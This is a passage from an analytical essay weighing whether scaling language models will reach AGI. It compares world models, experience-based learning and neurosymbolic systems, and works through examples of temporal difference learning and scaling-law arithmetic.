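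The argument is strongest for video. It is weaker for text because a language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each, so uncertainty doesn't force it to produce a blurred average of the two. A language model still has to predict details of wording that may not matter, but it has learned a great deal about the world while doing so.

A world model predicts the effects of actions, so a system can use one to plan. For example, a robot can encode its current camera image and a picture of the goal. It then considers many possible short series of movements, predicts the encoding that each would lead to, and picks the series whose predicted encoding is closest to that of the goal. After making the first movement, it takes a new image and repeats the process.

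Meta's V-JEPA 2 works in this way. Meta reported in 2025 that it had trained the system on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using the system could then pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks took only a few movements. Longer plans are harder because errors grow with each predicted step. If each step enlarges the error by 10%, an error of 1 millimetre becomes 2.6 millimetres after ten steps and about 117 millimetres after fifty.

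AMI Labs hopes to extend this kind of planning to abstract goals. Transformer gives the example of launching a product in a new market, which people break down into smaller and smaller steps. Nobody appears to have shown that a JEPA can do this. A robot can compare a camera image with a picture of the goal, but it is much less clear how a system would measure how far a company is from a successful launch.

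V-JEPA 2 also uses transformers, for both its encoder and its predictor. The main change is in what they learn to predict. If a larger version overtook language models, it would show that next-token prediction was the wrong training target, not that the transformer had an architectural limit. The large companies are pursuing world models too. Google DeepMind, for example, announced plans in early 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world".

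Some researchers think a system has to act, not just watch. The AAAI report's chapter on AI with a body argues that passive systems typically learn which things occur together, while a system that acts can test what causes what. But the chapter doesn't present a body as strictly necessary for learning about causes. A language model that changes a program, runs it and sees it crash is also doing a small experiment.

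### Learning from experience

Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out a central method for learning from experience, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will go from each situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it corrects the earlier estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The constant α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50% and, after the next moves, at 70%. With no immediate reward, α at 0.1 and γ at 1, it raises the earlier estimate to 52%. The program learns before the game ends, without a person labelling the position. The brain's dopamine system seems to use a very similar rule.

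Language models already undergo reinforcement learning, but only after learning to imitate human text. In Sutton's approach, experience would be the main source of knowledge and learning would never stop. AlphaZero remains the clearest success for learning without human examples, but it had exact rules, a definite winner and an almost unlimited supply of practice games, none of which is available to someone learning to run a business.

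Self-driving cars show how much experience such learning can require in a messier setting. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles and billions more in simulation, Transformer reports, whereas a learner in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving. At 30 miles an hour, that covers 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's distance. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, whose cars drove well long before they reached 200 million miles and have to meet a higher standard of safety than a new driver. But experience alone doesn't make a system learn as quickly as a person.

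A Waymo also can't write an article. No system trained only on its own experience appears to come close to the breadth of a language model, which starts with knowledge that people took centuries to write down. A world model might reduce the trial and error needed, which is why LeCun wants to combine the two approaches.

### Combining networks with rules

Neurosymbolic systems pair a neural network with a program that follows explicit rules. In AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, the program derives everything that follows from the known facts about a figure. If that doesn't yield a proof, a language model suggests an addition to the figure, and the program runs again.

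To prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB equals AC, the model might suggest adding the midpoint D of BC. The program can then show that the three sides of triangle ABD match those of triangle ACD, so the triangles are congruent and the two angles are equal. The model contributes an idea that would take a lot of computation to find by search, and the program guarantees that each step is valid.

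AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, close to the average of human gold medallists. Later in 2024, its successor and a related system, AlphaProof, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, general language models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard while reasoning in ordinary language, without a symbolic solver. This shows that a symbolic solver was not necessary in this field, though the developers haven't disclosed enough to establish which method is more efficient.

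Explicit rules still have an advantage where errors have serious consequences. The AAAI panel points to programs that verify the design of computer chips and software. But these programs can guarantee a correct result only if the facts they receive are correct. If a network misreads a drawing and reports two unequal sides of a triangle as equal, the program can reach false conclusions even though its reasoning is valid. Better rules can't correct the perception errors that account for most failures on tests such as Humanity's Sixth Sense.

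Marcus's favourite example of AI is AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. It is a good argument for specialised systems but a poor one against attention, which it uses extensively. The boundary between language models and neurosymbolic systems is also blurred. GPT-6 Astra planned its moves in ARC-AGI-3 by writing and running programs, so a neural network proposed rules and an ordinary computer executed them. On a generous definition, that is a neurosymbolic system, but a supporter of scaling could equally call it a language model with a tool.

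### Interests and track records

Fortune points out that forecasts of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware. OpenAI alone projected in 2025 that it would burn through about $115 billion by 2029. The sceptics have interests too. LeCun and Sutskever both run companies that need investors to believe in a different approach. Academics can rarely afford to train a leading model, which gives them a professional reason to hope that ideas will matter more than computing power.

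Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Brockman gained little by saying that AGI would still be jagged, and Kautz criticised his own colleagues when he said that researchers underestimate the best systems.

Neither the optimists nor the sceptics about scaling have a good forecasting record. In 2022, Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, declared that "The Game is Over" and only scale remained. Elon Musk predicted that AI smarter than any single human would arrive around the end of 2025. Among the sceptics, Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, a year before GPT-4, and Chollet expected language models to be a dead end. The optimists mostly got dates wrong, while the sceptics mostly underestimated what the next few models could do.

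### Failing, or only slower

In February 2026, Sam Altman told students at Stanford that he would bet there is "another new architecture to find", one that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language processing before them. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took this as an admission that AGI requires a new architecture.

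The rest of the talk doesn't support that reading. Altman was answering a question about which undervalued field today resembles OpenAI in its early years, and he added that models are now smart enough to help with the search. He also said that anyone in their second year would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", little more than two years later, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). He seems to expect methods close to the current ones to produce AGI, and a better architecture to bring further gains.

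The scaling law shows what such a gain could mean. If a developer divides a computing budget C well between model size and data, the prediction error is roughly

L = E + K/C^c

where c is about 0.15 with the values that Hoffmann and colleagues published. A new design could improve on the transformer in any of the three constants:

| Advantage of the new design | What a transformer would need to match it |
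|---|---|
| K is 29% lower | Ten times the computing power, at every level |
| c is 0.20 instead of 0.15, starting from equal performance | Ten times the computing power after the new design has grown a thousandfold, and a hundred times after a millionfold |
| E is lower | Below a certain error, no amount is enough |

If computing budgets quadrupled every year, a fixed tenfold advantage would equal about 20 months of budget growth. That could decide which company succeeds, but it would not make the transformer a dead end. A rival architecture would reveal a limit in the transformer only if it had a lower E, the average prediction error that remains however far a model is scaled, and the limit would apply only to that error.

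The replacement of LSTMs by transformers gives Marcus's reading some support. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers of the same size, but stopped benefiting from additional context after roughly a hundred tokens, while transformers kept improving. Transformers removed a weakness as well as reducing costs, so a new design that brought an equally large gain might also remove a weakness that transformers have now.

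No one appears to have compared the alternatives (JEPAs, experience-based learners and neurosymbolic systems) with a leading language model by training them all with the same computing power and testing them on the same broad set of abilities. The alternatives have mostly shown their best results on separate tasks, such as moving objects or proving geometry theorems.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a stronger form of scepticism, that current architectures may be unable either to reach AGI or to invent the architectures that could. If so, scaling them would not lead to AGI even indirectly. Altman is betting that they can invent such architectures. If a transformer designed its own successor, the transformer would still have been limited, but scaling would have led to a way around the limit. It would be good evidence for his view if AI systems,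 largely by themselves, found a design that beat the transformer at equal cost across many model sizes.
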